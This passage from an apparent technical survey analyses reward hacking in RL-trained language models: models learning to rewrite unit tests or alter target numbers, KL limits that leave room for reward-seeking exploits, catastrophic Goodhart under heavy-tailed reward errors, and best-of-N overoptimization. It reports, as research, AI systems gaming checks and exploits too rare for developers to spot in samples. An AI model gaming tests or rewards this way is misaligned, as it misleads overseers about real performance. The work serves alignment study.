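The exploit rate was still close to zero after this fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning it rose to 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it exceeded 96% for both in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

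A control experiment makes contamination the likely cause. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the examples and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the problems. On the remaining 22% or so, an exploit would have received a higher reward than the model's honest attempts. The clean model also gave exploits some probability, because softmax never assigns exactly zero. Its near-zero exploit rate is therefore more consistent with a failure to find and reinforce exploits than with a lack of incentive.

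In another experiment, the team kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Larger shares led to earlier exploitation in all three small models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only how quickly exploitation rose, and the exploit rate reached about 80% in every case. The same model had stayed below 20% after the original fine-tuning, which included roughly twice as many exploits as the 100 in the 5% condition. The share of exploits in the examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

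The examples also influenced which exploit the model learned. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in almost every exploit. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number. This comparison is weaker evidence than the clean-data control because the models differ. Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient in their training settings, so their results are relevant to discovery and amplification but do not test the log(1/p) threshold.

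### Amplifying what exists or producing something new

Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes exploits more common or merely preserves those of the starting model. Li and colleagues contrast results like those from *Countdown-Code* with Zhang's 2026 comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which suggests that the starting model had already produced the wrong programs the trained model wrote. Their possible explanation is that rewriting the test file works on every problem, whereas the weaknesses in Zhang's tests differed from task to task. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has measured how the models' errors in those studies were distributed across prompts.

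A similar dispute concerns reasoning ability. Li and colleagues cite Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), among others, for the view that reinforcement learning with automatic checks sharpens a base model's abilities without expanding them. The tilting formula is compatible with that view, but it also allows a response's probability to rise from one in a billion to near certainty, which most observers would call a new ability. Sampling cannot prove that an answer had zero probability under the base model. If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and a training run of tens of thousands of samples could find one.

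Results about reasoning are also weak evidence about exploits. A difficult proof may need dozens of correct steps, while a model can use a single line of code to replace a test. A model that cannot learn the proof through reinforcement learning might still learn the exploit easily.

### Why imitation leaves room for inhuman behavior

So far we have taken p as given. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a reference policy trained to imitate people must give some probability to things people would never do. Their argument starts from the direction of the KL that training reduces. Training a model to predict human text reduces the KL of human behavior from the model, which penalizes the model heavily for giving low probability to what people write, but very little for giving a small probability to what they don't write.

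Suppose people never take a certain action, and a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL of human behavior from the model is then 0.001 nats, but the KL of the model from human behavior is infinite because people give the action zero probability. Reinforcement learning can make the action certain if the limit on KL from the model is at least 6.9 nats. A small KL from an imitator therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL from the people it imitates.

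More data reduces this leftover probability, but the KL divergence needed to make an unseen action certain grows slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate, gives an action that has not occurred in n relevant decisions a probability of 1/(n + 2). Making that action certain would take 13.8 nats after a million decisions and 20.7 nats after a billion.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor. It includes every computable hypothesis about how people behave, and a hypothesis's prior weight halves with each additional bit in its program. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be modified so that its predictions stay the same until some event that has never happened before, then switch to predicting nearly optimal pursuit of reward. Existing data can't distinguish the two versions, so their relative weights remain unchanged.

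If the modification takes Δ extra bits, the modified version has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight, and this fraction takes the place of p. Once the event occurs, following the reward-seeking policy for any length of time adds at most about Δ · ln 2 nats of KL divergence in total, or 14 nats for 20 bits. The extra bits mainly describe the event, the reward function and a search for good actions. More training data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

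The qualitative part of this argument holds for any imitator that leaves some probability on behavior people never show. The theorem is narrower because it relies on Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute, and it gives no usable number of bits for an actual language model. It shows that a reward-seeking policy exists at a modest KL divergence, but not that training would find it. The bound is tight only for behavior with a short description, and a real model can give a long, arbitrary string a probability far below one divided by the size of its training data.

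Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. A trained agent played a teacher, and the original Mixtral played the student. The agent was rewarded when a second model judged the student's replies positive in tone. They built the agent so that its KL from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also gave empty replies, each of which earned a neutral score of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies within the 256-token limit. The agent incurred most of the KL in the first few turns, because once the conversation contained several empty turns, more of them were likely under Mixtral itself. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget moving toward the same behavior but could not produce it consistently. In paired comparisons,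 GPT-3.5 rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

The budgets look even smaller per token, since 20 nats spread over 256 tokens is about 0.08 nats each. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend watching the total KL. With the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones.

A KL divergence of 10 nats would suggest that a teacher stays silent throughout 1 in 22,000 conversations of the kind in Mixtral's training data. They consider even that rate implausibly high, but they did not measure the actual rate, and scraped web text may contain broken transcripts with empty turns. The experiment also does not establish whether the best ways to earn reward are generally simple, as the full argument requires. Training did find behavior that direct sampling would probably have missed. At 20 nats, the behavior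 would appear about once in 485 million conversations, but training could reach it gradually because each silent exchange saves tokens.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis in a set of plausible hypotheses about human behavior. If the true hypothesis is in the set, no action gets more probability than people give it, so actions people would never take get none. A limit on KL from this reference policy is then at least as strict as the same limit on KL from human behavior. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent must ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute such a policy for a language model, so they could not test it.

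## How does a heavy-tailed error raise the proxy reward without raising true utility?

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, for any proxy reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches that reward at that divergence with almost no gain in true utility. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Very large errors are much harder to produce when errors are light-tailed, because they are so rare that producing them takes a large KL divergence.

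### What a KL limit guarantees when tails are light

As the derivation of exponential tilting showed, no policy's penalized objective can exceed β · ln Z. Write λ for 1/β and μ for the average proxy reward under the reference policy. Rearranging gives, for every policy π and every λ above 0,

E_π[U] − μ ≤ KL/λ + (1/λ) · ln E_ref[exp(λ(U − μ))].

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses it to limit how far training can raise a reward. He assumes that the reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that ln E_ref[exp(λ(U − μ))] is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly. The inequality then becomes

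E_π[U] − μ ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

It holds for every λ, so we can pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is λ = √(2 · KL)/σ, which makes the two terms equal and gives

E_π[U] − μ ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

With σ = 1, the gain is at most 1 at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats and at most 3.2 at 5 nats. Normally distributed rewards reach this limit under exponential tilting, so tightening it requires further assumptions. Mroueh points out that a better training algorithm cannot beat the limit, since the derivation does not depend on how the policy was found.

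For somewhat heavier tails, such as exponential ones, his limit is σ · √(2 · KL) + c · KL, where c is a second scale. For an exponential reward with mean 1, both scales can be 1, and a KL divergence of 5 nats then allows a gain of at most 8.2. He suggests looking for reference policies whose rewards have these heavier tails, because they leave more room for improvement. This is good advice if the high rewards reflect true utility, but heavier tails leave more room for exploits if the high rewards reflect errors.

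With a heavy-tailed reward, E_ref[exp(λ(U − μ))] is infinite for every λ above 0, so the inequality gives no finite bound on the gain. This alone doesn't show that a large gain is possible at a small KL, because a different argument might still give a finite bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's first theorem shows that no such bound exists.

### Raising the probability of an extreme reward

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any ε > 0, however small, Kwa and colleagues construct another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

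We shift the rewards so that their reference mean is 0, and write S(t) for the reference probability of a reward above t. For a number c and a threshold t larger than c, we multiply the probabilities of all rewards above t by a single factor that changes their total from S(t) to c/t. We then multiply the probabilities of all other rewards by another single factor so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

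To see what happens to the mean, note that this moves a probability of c/t − S(t) from below the threshold to above it. Rewards above the threshold average more than t, and those below it average less than 0. The mean therefore rises by more than

t · (c/t − S(t)) = c − t · S(t).

Because the original mean is finite, t · S(t) shrinks to zero as t grows. In the limit, the gain is at least c.

The KL is simple to write down because there are only two density ratios, one on each side of the threshold:

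KL = (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − S(t))] + (c/t) · ln[(c/t)/S(t)].

The first term goes to zero as t grows. The second is at most (c/t) · ln(1/S(t)), since c/t is below 1. Because the tail is heavy, for any a > 0, S(t) is larger than exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then ln(1/S(t)) is less than a·t, and the second term is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL goes to zero. We can therefore fix c above the desired gain and then raise t until the KL is below ε.

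The same calculation shows how much KL the same gain requires under lighter tails. For an exponential tail, S(t) = exp(−t), the KL approaches c nats as t grows. For a normal distribution, ln(1/S(t)) grows with the square of t, so the KL increases as the threshold rises. For a tail of exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1, the KL is roughly c/t^(1−θ), which shrinks to zero, but sometimes very slowly. With θ = 0.5, a threshold of 10,000 brings the KL down to about c/100. With θ = 0.9, the same reduction takes a threshold of 10^20, and the reference probability of exceeding it is exp(−10^18), far below that of any response of realistic length. The theorem covers both values of θ, but only θ = 0.5 is a plausible concern for a language model.

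### A power-law example

Suppose the error follows P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87, so most errors are small. Errors above any threshold t average 1.5t. Take c = 10 and t = 1,000. Under the reference policy, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion, and the new policy raises this to 10/1,000, or 1%. The average error then rises by

0.01 · (1,500 − 1.5) = 15.0,

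and the KL is

0.99 · ln(0.99) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/10^−9) = −0.010 + 0.161 = 0.151 nats.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Rise in average error | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.151 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.00029 |

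From the first row to the last, the exploits become 10,000 times rarer under the new policy and 10,000 times larger, so the gain hardly changes. The KL falls because the policy departs from the reference less often, while the KL added by each departure grows only logarithmically. For a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a KL of 15²/(2 · 0.75), or 150 nats.

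The gain can also grow while the KL shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails also shrink like 1/x³. They give rewards above the threshold t a probability of 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. Using this probability with the power law and a threshold of 10 billion raises the average error by 150 at a KL of about 0.0000005 nats.

Such a policy would be hard to distinguish from the reference policy by its output. With a threshold of 1,000,000, a developer who read 1,000 responses would have about a 1% chance of seeing an exploit. In the other 99% of cases, the sample's average proxy reward would look normal, because the whole gain comes from responses outside the sample.

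### From reward distributions to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of rewards. Theorem 3 extends the result to policies that choose one token at a time, as language models do. It requires that each choice of token have only one possible outcome and that the reward depend only on the finished text. Ordinary text generation meets both conditions because choosing a token just adds it to the text.

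The proof first applies the construction to whole responses. It multiplies the reference probability of every response with a reward above t by one factor, and that of every other response by another. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and reference distributions is the same whether computed over responses or over rewards.

A language model can produce any distribution over responses by giving each next token its conditional probability under that distribution, given the text so far. The KL for the whole response is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the texts the new policy writes. The theorem limits the average KL per token, which can't be larger than this sum.

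For example, suppose all the exploits in the row for t = 1,000 begin with a token that the reference policy picks once in 1,000 responses. The new policy picks it in 1.1% of responses, which adds 0.016 nats to the KL divergence. After that token, the chance of an exploit rises from one in a million to 91%. This drastic change adds only 0.135 nats because the KL divergence is an average over the new policy's responses, and few of them begin with that token. The two parts add up to the 0.151 nats in the table.

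A model that runs programs or searches the web doesn't fully control what text comes next, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

### Why true utility barely rises

The limit on light-tailed rewards also applies to true utility V. If V is sub-Gaussian with scale 1, a policy with a KL of 0.151 nats can raise the average V by at most √(2 · 0.151), or 0.55, and a policy with a KL of 0.00029 nats can raise it by at most 0.024. Both policies raise the average error by 15.

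Theorem 2 states more generally that if a quantity is light-tailed and the KL is bounded, the rise in its average is also bounded and goes to zero as the KL does. One can prove this by setting λ = √KL in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The first term is then √KL, and the second also goes to zero as λ does, because a light upper tail guarantees that the exponential average is finite for small λ.

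Combining the theorems gives Corollary 1. If true utility is light-tailed and the reward model's errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero and whose proxy reward goes to infinity, while their average utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. This result doesn't require utility and error to be independent, but the guarantees that Kwa and colleagues give for light-tailed errors do.

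The corollary rules out a large improvement in utility, but not a large loss. If V has a heavy lower tail, meaning that disastrous responses are not extremely rare, Theorem 1 applies to −V, so utility can fall by an arbitrarily large amount at a small KL. Suppose the exploits in the policy with t = 1,000 each have a utility of −1,000. They make up 1% of responses, so they lower average utility by about 10, at the same KL of 0.151 nats. The corollary also doesn't cover a V with a heavy upper tail, in which case a policy with a small KL could raise utility enormously by making rare, excellent responses more common.

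### When there is a largest error

Theorem 1 assumes unbounded errors, but a real model has finitely many possible responses, so its errors are bounded. Even so, a single kind of very large error can be enough to keep the policy that maximizes proxy reward under a KL cap from gaining much utility. Suppose a few responses, called exploits, each have an error of 10,000 and together have a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy, while every other response has an error of 0. Let utility be standard normal (a smooth approximation to a large finite set) and independent of the error, so that exploits are on average no better or worse than other responses.

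With a cap of 5 nats, the policy with the highest average proxy reward is the reference policy tilted at the β that gives a KL of 5. If the error is independent of utility, tilting raises average utility by 1/β. That shift contributes 1/(2β²) nats to the KL, and the larger share of exploits among responses accounts for the rest. Solving for β gives about 507. Exploits then make up 26.9% of responses, and the average proxy reward rises by about 2,700, while average utility rises by 1/507, or 0.002. Without the error, average utility could have risen by √10, or 3.2, under the same cap.

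This happens because making exploits more common raises the average proxy reward more per nat of KL than raising utility does. At the optimum, each additional nat used to make exploits more common adds about 507 to the average proxy reward. Once average utility has risen by v, another nat used to raise it adds only about 1/v. The optimum therefore uses KL to raise utility only until 1/v falls to 507.

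| Error of the exploits | Share of exploits | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exploits | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 17% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 27% | 27 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 0.002 |

An error of 10 already removes two-fifths of the possible gain in utility, and raises the proxy reward only slightly above what it would be without exploits. Tightening the cap doesn't help much. With an error of 10,000 and a cap of 0.1 nats, exploits still make up 0.7% of responses. The proxy reward rises by 68 and utility by less than 0.002, although the cap would allow utility to rise by 0.45.

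The σ · √(2 · KL) limit still holds here, since every bounded reward is sub-Gaussian, but it gives no useful protection. The sub-Gaussian condition has to hold for every λ, and with exploits this large, that requires a σ of about 1,550. A developer could calculate that figure only if they already knew about the exploits. If they instead estimated the proxy reward's standard deviation from a few thousand responses and used that for σ, they would get about 1.05 and conclude that 5 nats of KL divergence could raise the proxy reward by no more than about 3.3.

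### Would optimization choose such a policy?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that there are policies with a high proxy reward, a low KL and no gain in utility. They don't prove that training finds these policies, or that every policy with a very high proxy reward has low utility. Suppose the KL cap is 5 nats, utility is standard normal, and an independent error follows the 1/x³ power law. A policy could use 0.0003 nats to raise the average error by 15 and the rest to raise utility by almost 3.2. With strictly heavy-tailed errors, exploiting the error takes so little KL that it need not reduce the gain in utility at all. A very high proxy reward is then no evidence of a gain in utility, but it doesn't rule one out.

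Kwa and colleagues nevertheless think that a cap on KL, or a penalty adjusted to reach a target KL, is likely to leave average utility close to its reference level. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how large its exploits are. At a fixed KL, it can make the exploits larger only by exploiting less often or by lowering quality. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality is much the better option. The example in which the error has a maximum supports their conclusion, but there the exploits cannot get any larger, so the best policy lowers quality to exploit more often.

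However, their comparison between quality and frequency depends on the tail. Under the 1/x³ power law, a policy that can use half a nat of KL on exploits can raise the average error by 2.2 if it exploits 10% of the time. If it exploits 1% of the time, it can raise the average by about 1.7 million, because it can use more KL per exploit to reach far rarer and larger errors. Exploiting less often can therefore be very effective too, until the policy reaches the largest error available. The argument about quality is more convincing when there is such a limit.

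Under a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues expect the KL to grow along with the reward. The tilting formula supports this. For the optimal policy to produce a one-in-a-billion exploit with a lead of 1,500 only 1% of the time, β would have to be about 93, whereas a normal value is something like 0.1. A normal penalty would therefore not hold training at the low-KL policy that the theorem describes. Kwa and colleagues allow that utility could also grow without limit in this case. But they warn, following Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), that pursuing an imperfect proxy to extremes can lower utility when utility and error compete for the same limited resources.

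The conclusion about near-optimal policies can be proved when training maximizes s(E[U]) − β · KL, where s is an increasing function, such as a sigmoid, that approaches but never exceeds 1. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policies bring s(E[U]) arbitrarily close to 1 at almost no KL, so the objective can also get arbitrarily close to 1. A policy within δ of that value must have a KL of at most δ/β. If β = 1, δ = 0.01 and utility is light-tailed with scale 1, average utility can rise by at most 0.14. Near-optimal policies therefore gain almost nothing in utility. This result depends on applying s to the average reward, which leaves the scores of individual responses unbounded. Bounding each response's reward separately makes the tail light and removes the problem that the theorem describes.

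### Training with artificially heavy-tailed rewards

The exploits in these examples can have reference probabilities of one in a billion or less, so a training run would normally reach them only through partial exploits. Kwa and colleagues tested a case in which partial exploits exist. They trained the language model Pythia 1B using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the score from a reward model, also derived from Pythia 1B, as a stand-in for true utility, and added a heavy-tailed error based on how many times the word "the" occurred in a response of up to 256 tokens. They used a penalty that was automatically adjusted toward a KL of 0.5, and they did not clip the rewards.

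Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but used "the" more often than usual. Later its responses contained "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. Each additional "the" increased the reward, so the model could reach these extreme responses gradually.

The test shows that a standard algorithm with an adaptive KL penalty can fail this way when the error is deliberately made heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues caution that the result depends on training settings, that clipping the rewards would have prevented it, and that heavy-tailed errors need not always lead to catastrophic Goodhart. They describe the responses and the proxy reward but give no figures for the stand-in utility, so the test doesn't show how much utility was gained or lost. A KL target is also weaker than a cap. If β can rise by at most 2% per update, as in the controller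 that Ziegler and colleagues used, it takes more than 1,000 updates to grow a billionfold, and rewards that grow faster than β can outweigh the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues measured a stand-in for utility in a larger set of runs in 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on conversations, then trained it for up to 1,500 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. A reward model with half a billion parameters provided the proxy reward. A stronger reward model, not used in training, provided the stand-in for utility, called the gold score, on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

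To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power κ and kept its sign. With κ = 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 2 becomes 256. The order of the responses stays the same, so the proxy reward makes the same ranking mistakes. With κ = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, and β = 1, the proxy and gold scores stayed closer together than with κ = 6, 8 or 10. At these higher values, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the gold score rose at first and then collapsed. The same pattern appeared when they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead.

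The ranking mistakes were the same at every κ, so they can't explain the difference between these runs. But besides changing the tail, the power transformation magnifies every score above 1. This makes a penalty with β = 1 weaker relative to the reward, which may explain part of the collapse. The gold score also fell only after the KL had grown, as in the earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues with unmodified rewards. The policies in Theorem 1 have a very high proxy reward at a KL near zero, and neither set of experiments shows training reaching such a policy.

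## Does picking the best of N samples fail in the same way?

Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, so it makes no response more than N times as likely as under the reference policy. It therefore can't combine a very high proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero, as the policies that Kwa and colleagues constructed do. But heavy-tailed errors can still make it fail. As N grows, average utility typically rises at first and then falls back toward the reference policy's level, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

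### No response becomes more than N times as likely

Best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the N draws. If the response has reference probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) use this limit to bound the KL. They also give the exact probability of returning a response whose score is unique. It is F^N − G^N, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the response and G is the chance that it scores lower.

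The low-KL policies of the previous section multiply the probability of high-error responses by far more than any practical N. One of them produced errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, ten million times as often as the reference policy, at a KL of 0.151 nats. Best-of-N needs about ten million samples to match that rate. Its KL is then about 15 nats, a hundred times higher, because it also replaces the other 99% of responses with unusually high-scoring ones.

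To calculate the KL, describe each response by its quantile u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below it. If no two responses tie, the quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and the quantile of the best of N draws has density N · u^(N−1). Therefore

KL = ∫ N · u^(N−1) · ln(N · u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This gives 3.6 nats at N = 100, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.1 at N = 65,536. For a finite set of responses the formula is an upper bound.

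These limits apply only to a developer who always returns the best response. Zhang and colleagues analyze a selector that takes the largest of n heavy-tailed values with a small probability, proportional to 1/ln n, and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the average selected value increases without limit, while a KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded. The same method works with the 1/x³ power law, where returning the best of a billion draws 1% of the time, and a random draw otherwise, raises the average error by about 13.5 at a KL of at most 0.2 nats.

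### Only the ranking of scores counts

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the proxy rewards. Applying any strictly increasing function to them, such as doubling or a sigmoid, doesn't change which sample is selected. Clipping rewards at a maximum can change the selection because it creates ties. But the KL-penalized optimum depends on the scale of the reward.

The earlier three-response example shows how much this can matter. In that example, B's reward of 1 is all utility, while the reward of 5 for C, a much rarer response, is all error.

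| N | C's probability | Average proxy reward | Average utility | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.04 | 0.99 | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.65 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.53 | 0.37 | 6.01 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 5.00 | below 0.001 | 9.21 |

Best-of-N's average utility peaks at 0.99 when N is 66, with a KL of 2.3 nats. The KL-penalized policy with the same KL produces C 29% of the time, and its average utility is only 0.27. Exponential tilting favors C because its reward is 4 higher than B's, whereas best-of-N depends only on how the rewards rank, so the size of the gap has no effect.

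Best-of-N can also do harm by ignoring the size of the lead. If C scored only 0.001 more than B, exponential tilting would hardly favor C over B, but the best of 10,000 draws would still be C 63% of the time. At large N, best-of-N selects a common enough exploit however small its lead, and average utility can fall below the reference policy's, which is 0.10 here.

You can't tell from the tail of the proxy reward alone whether best-of-N will fail, because a strictly increasing function can turn a heavy-tailed proxy reward into a bounded one without changing which responses are selected. The tail of the error still matters because it affects how much utility the highest-ranked responses have.

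### Why a very high score can stop indicating utility

Kwa and colleagues analyze a method similar to best-of-N. It picks a response at random from those with a proxy reward of at least t. If t is set so that 1 in N responses qualify, the method's KL is ln N, about one nat more than best-of-N's. Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the average utility of the qualifying responses returns to the reference average as t rises.

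The theorem assumes that utility and error are independent and that utility has a finite mean. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. This means that as x grows, the chance that the sum of two independent errors exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single error does. A very large sum then almost always comes from one very large error. Power laws and lognormal distributions meet this condition, as do tails that shrink like exp(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1.

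Utility must also have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some p above 1, the ratio

t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t)

must go to zero as t grows. If the error's tail shrinks like 1/x³, a utility tail that shrinks like 1/x⁵ is light enough, but the theorem does not cover one that shrinks like 1/x^3.5.

The result holds because one extreme error explains a very high score better than high utility does. To reach a score of t, a response with utility 2 needs an error of t − 2, while a response with utility 0 needs an error of t. The table shows how many times as likely the first response is to reach t as the second.

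| Threshold t | Normal error (variance 1) | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error, 1/x³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | about 4,700 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | about 80 million | 7.4 | 1.95 |
| 100 | about 10^86 | 7.4 | 1.06 |

Under the power law, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 98, so the two responses are almost equally likely to pass a threshold of 100. Responses that pass therefore have almost the same mix of utilities as those that don't.

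The proof has to show that unusual utilities don't change this conclusion. Responses with very low utility are rare and need even larger errors to pass the threshold. Under the subexponential condition, a moderately high utility combined with a moderately large error is less likely than a single extreme error. Utility almost reaching the threshold by itself is much rarer than an error of that size, because utility has a lighter tail.

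### A limited proxy reward does not guarantee utility

At a fixed N, heavy-tailed errors can't raise best-of-N's proxy reward without limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, best-of-N raises the average reward by at most order (ln N)^(1/θ). For θ = 0.5, which allows heavy tails, the bound grows as the square of ln N. They conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when rewards have such tails, whereas a KL cap alone does not prevent it.

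This bound applies only to the proxy reward. Suppose utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy reward adds an independent error X with P(X > x) = exp(−√x). The largest of 1,000 errors then averages about 58, compared with 2 for a single error. A response with utility 2 is only about 14% more likely to score above 58 than one with utility 0. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses therefore has an average utility of only about 0.08, although its proxy reward is on average more than 50 higher than that of a single response. With a million responses, the largest error averages about 209, and the average utility of the selected response is even closer to zero.

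### The simulation by Kwa and colleagues

Kwa and colleagues tested their prediction by adding independent utilities and errors and selecting the best of N, for N from 1 to 65,536. They repeated the selection 100 times. Utility had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks like 1/x^10. Errors had a standard deviation of 1 in all but one case, so the proxy reward had a correlation of 0.89 with utility and was a good guide to ordinary responses.

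With normal errors, average utility rose steadily with N. Three other error distributions (lognormal, and t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom) were each tested with the two utility distributions. In five of the six combinations, average utility rose and then started to decline at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, average utility never rose significantly above zero.

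The remaining combination had t-distributed errors with 5 degrees of freedom and t-distributed utility with 10. Kwa and colleagues report a peak near N = 100,000 followed by a decline, but that N is larger than any they say they tested. Another combination, lognormal errors with t-distributed utility, does not meet the conditions of Theorem 5, because the t-distribution's power-law tail eventually becomes heavier than the lognormal tail. Its decline should reverse at some much larger N, where extreme utilities become more common than extreme errors.

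The averages are also fairly noisy, because each comes from only 100 repetitions. If the utilities of selected responses vary about as much as those of ordinary ones, each average has a standard error of 0.2, so the simulation is better evidence for the general pattern than for the location of the peak.

### How utility depends on rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more detailed account for bounded utility, such as whether an answer is correct. Let Q(u) be the average utility of responses at score quantile u. The best of N draws has quantile density N · u^(N−1), so its average utility is

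∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

At N = 64, about half the weight in this integral lies above the 99th percentile. A reward model can therefore rank most responses well and still select poorly if it ranks the top 1% badly.

Another draw changes the outcome only if it beats the current best. The chance that the best of N is below quantile u and the next draw is above it is u^N · (1 − u). This chance is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so whether a hundredth draw helps depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling near the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that average utility can decline with N only if Q declines somewhere, and that its curve has no more turning points than Q.

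Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They conclude that average utility changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative utility, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose Q is 0.5 up to the 90th percentile, 1 from there to the 99th, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Average utility then rises from 0.54 at N = 1 to 0.76 at N = 20, falls to 0.10 at N = 1,000, and rises again to almost 1 at N = 100,000. The version by Gui and colleagues avoids this problem because it guarantees a single peak only when Q itself has one.

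### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

To study the top-ranked responses, Gui and colleagues assume that the score is bounded utility plus an independent error. At a given score, a response with one more unit of utility has one unit less of error. The limit of the selected response's average utility as N grows depends on how much more likely the smaller error is than the larger one.

With normal errors, this advantage grows without limit as the score rises, so average utility never declines as N grows and approaches its highest possible value. The approach can be very slow. If utility is either 0 or 1, the gap between average utility and 1 shrinks more slowly than any negative power of N.

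A Laplace distribution has exponential tails on both sides. If the error has this distribution with scale b, an error one unit smaller is exp(1/b) times as likely, however high the score. Average utility then rises and levels off at the value that exponential tilting on utility itself would reach with β = b. For example, if half of all answers are correct and b = 1, at most 73% of selected answers will be correct, however large N is.

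With heavy-tailed errors, the advantage disappears at very high scores, and average utility returns to the reference average as N grows. If any N improves on that average, some finite N must be best. Gui and colleagues calculate the best N for a case where correct and incorrect answers are equally common and the errors are t-distributed. It is 5 with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with 5. Tripling the scale of the errors barely changed these values.

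All three results require errors to be independent of utility. If errors vary most among low-utility responses, even normally distributed errors can push average utility below the reference level.

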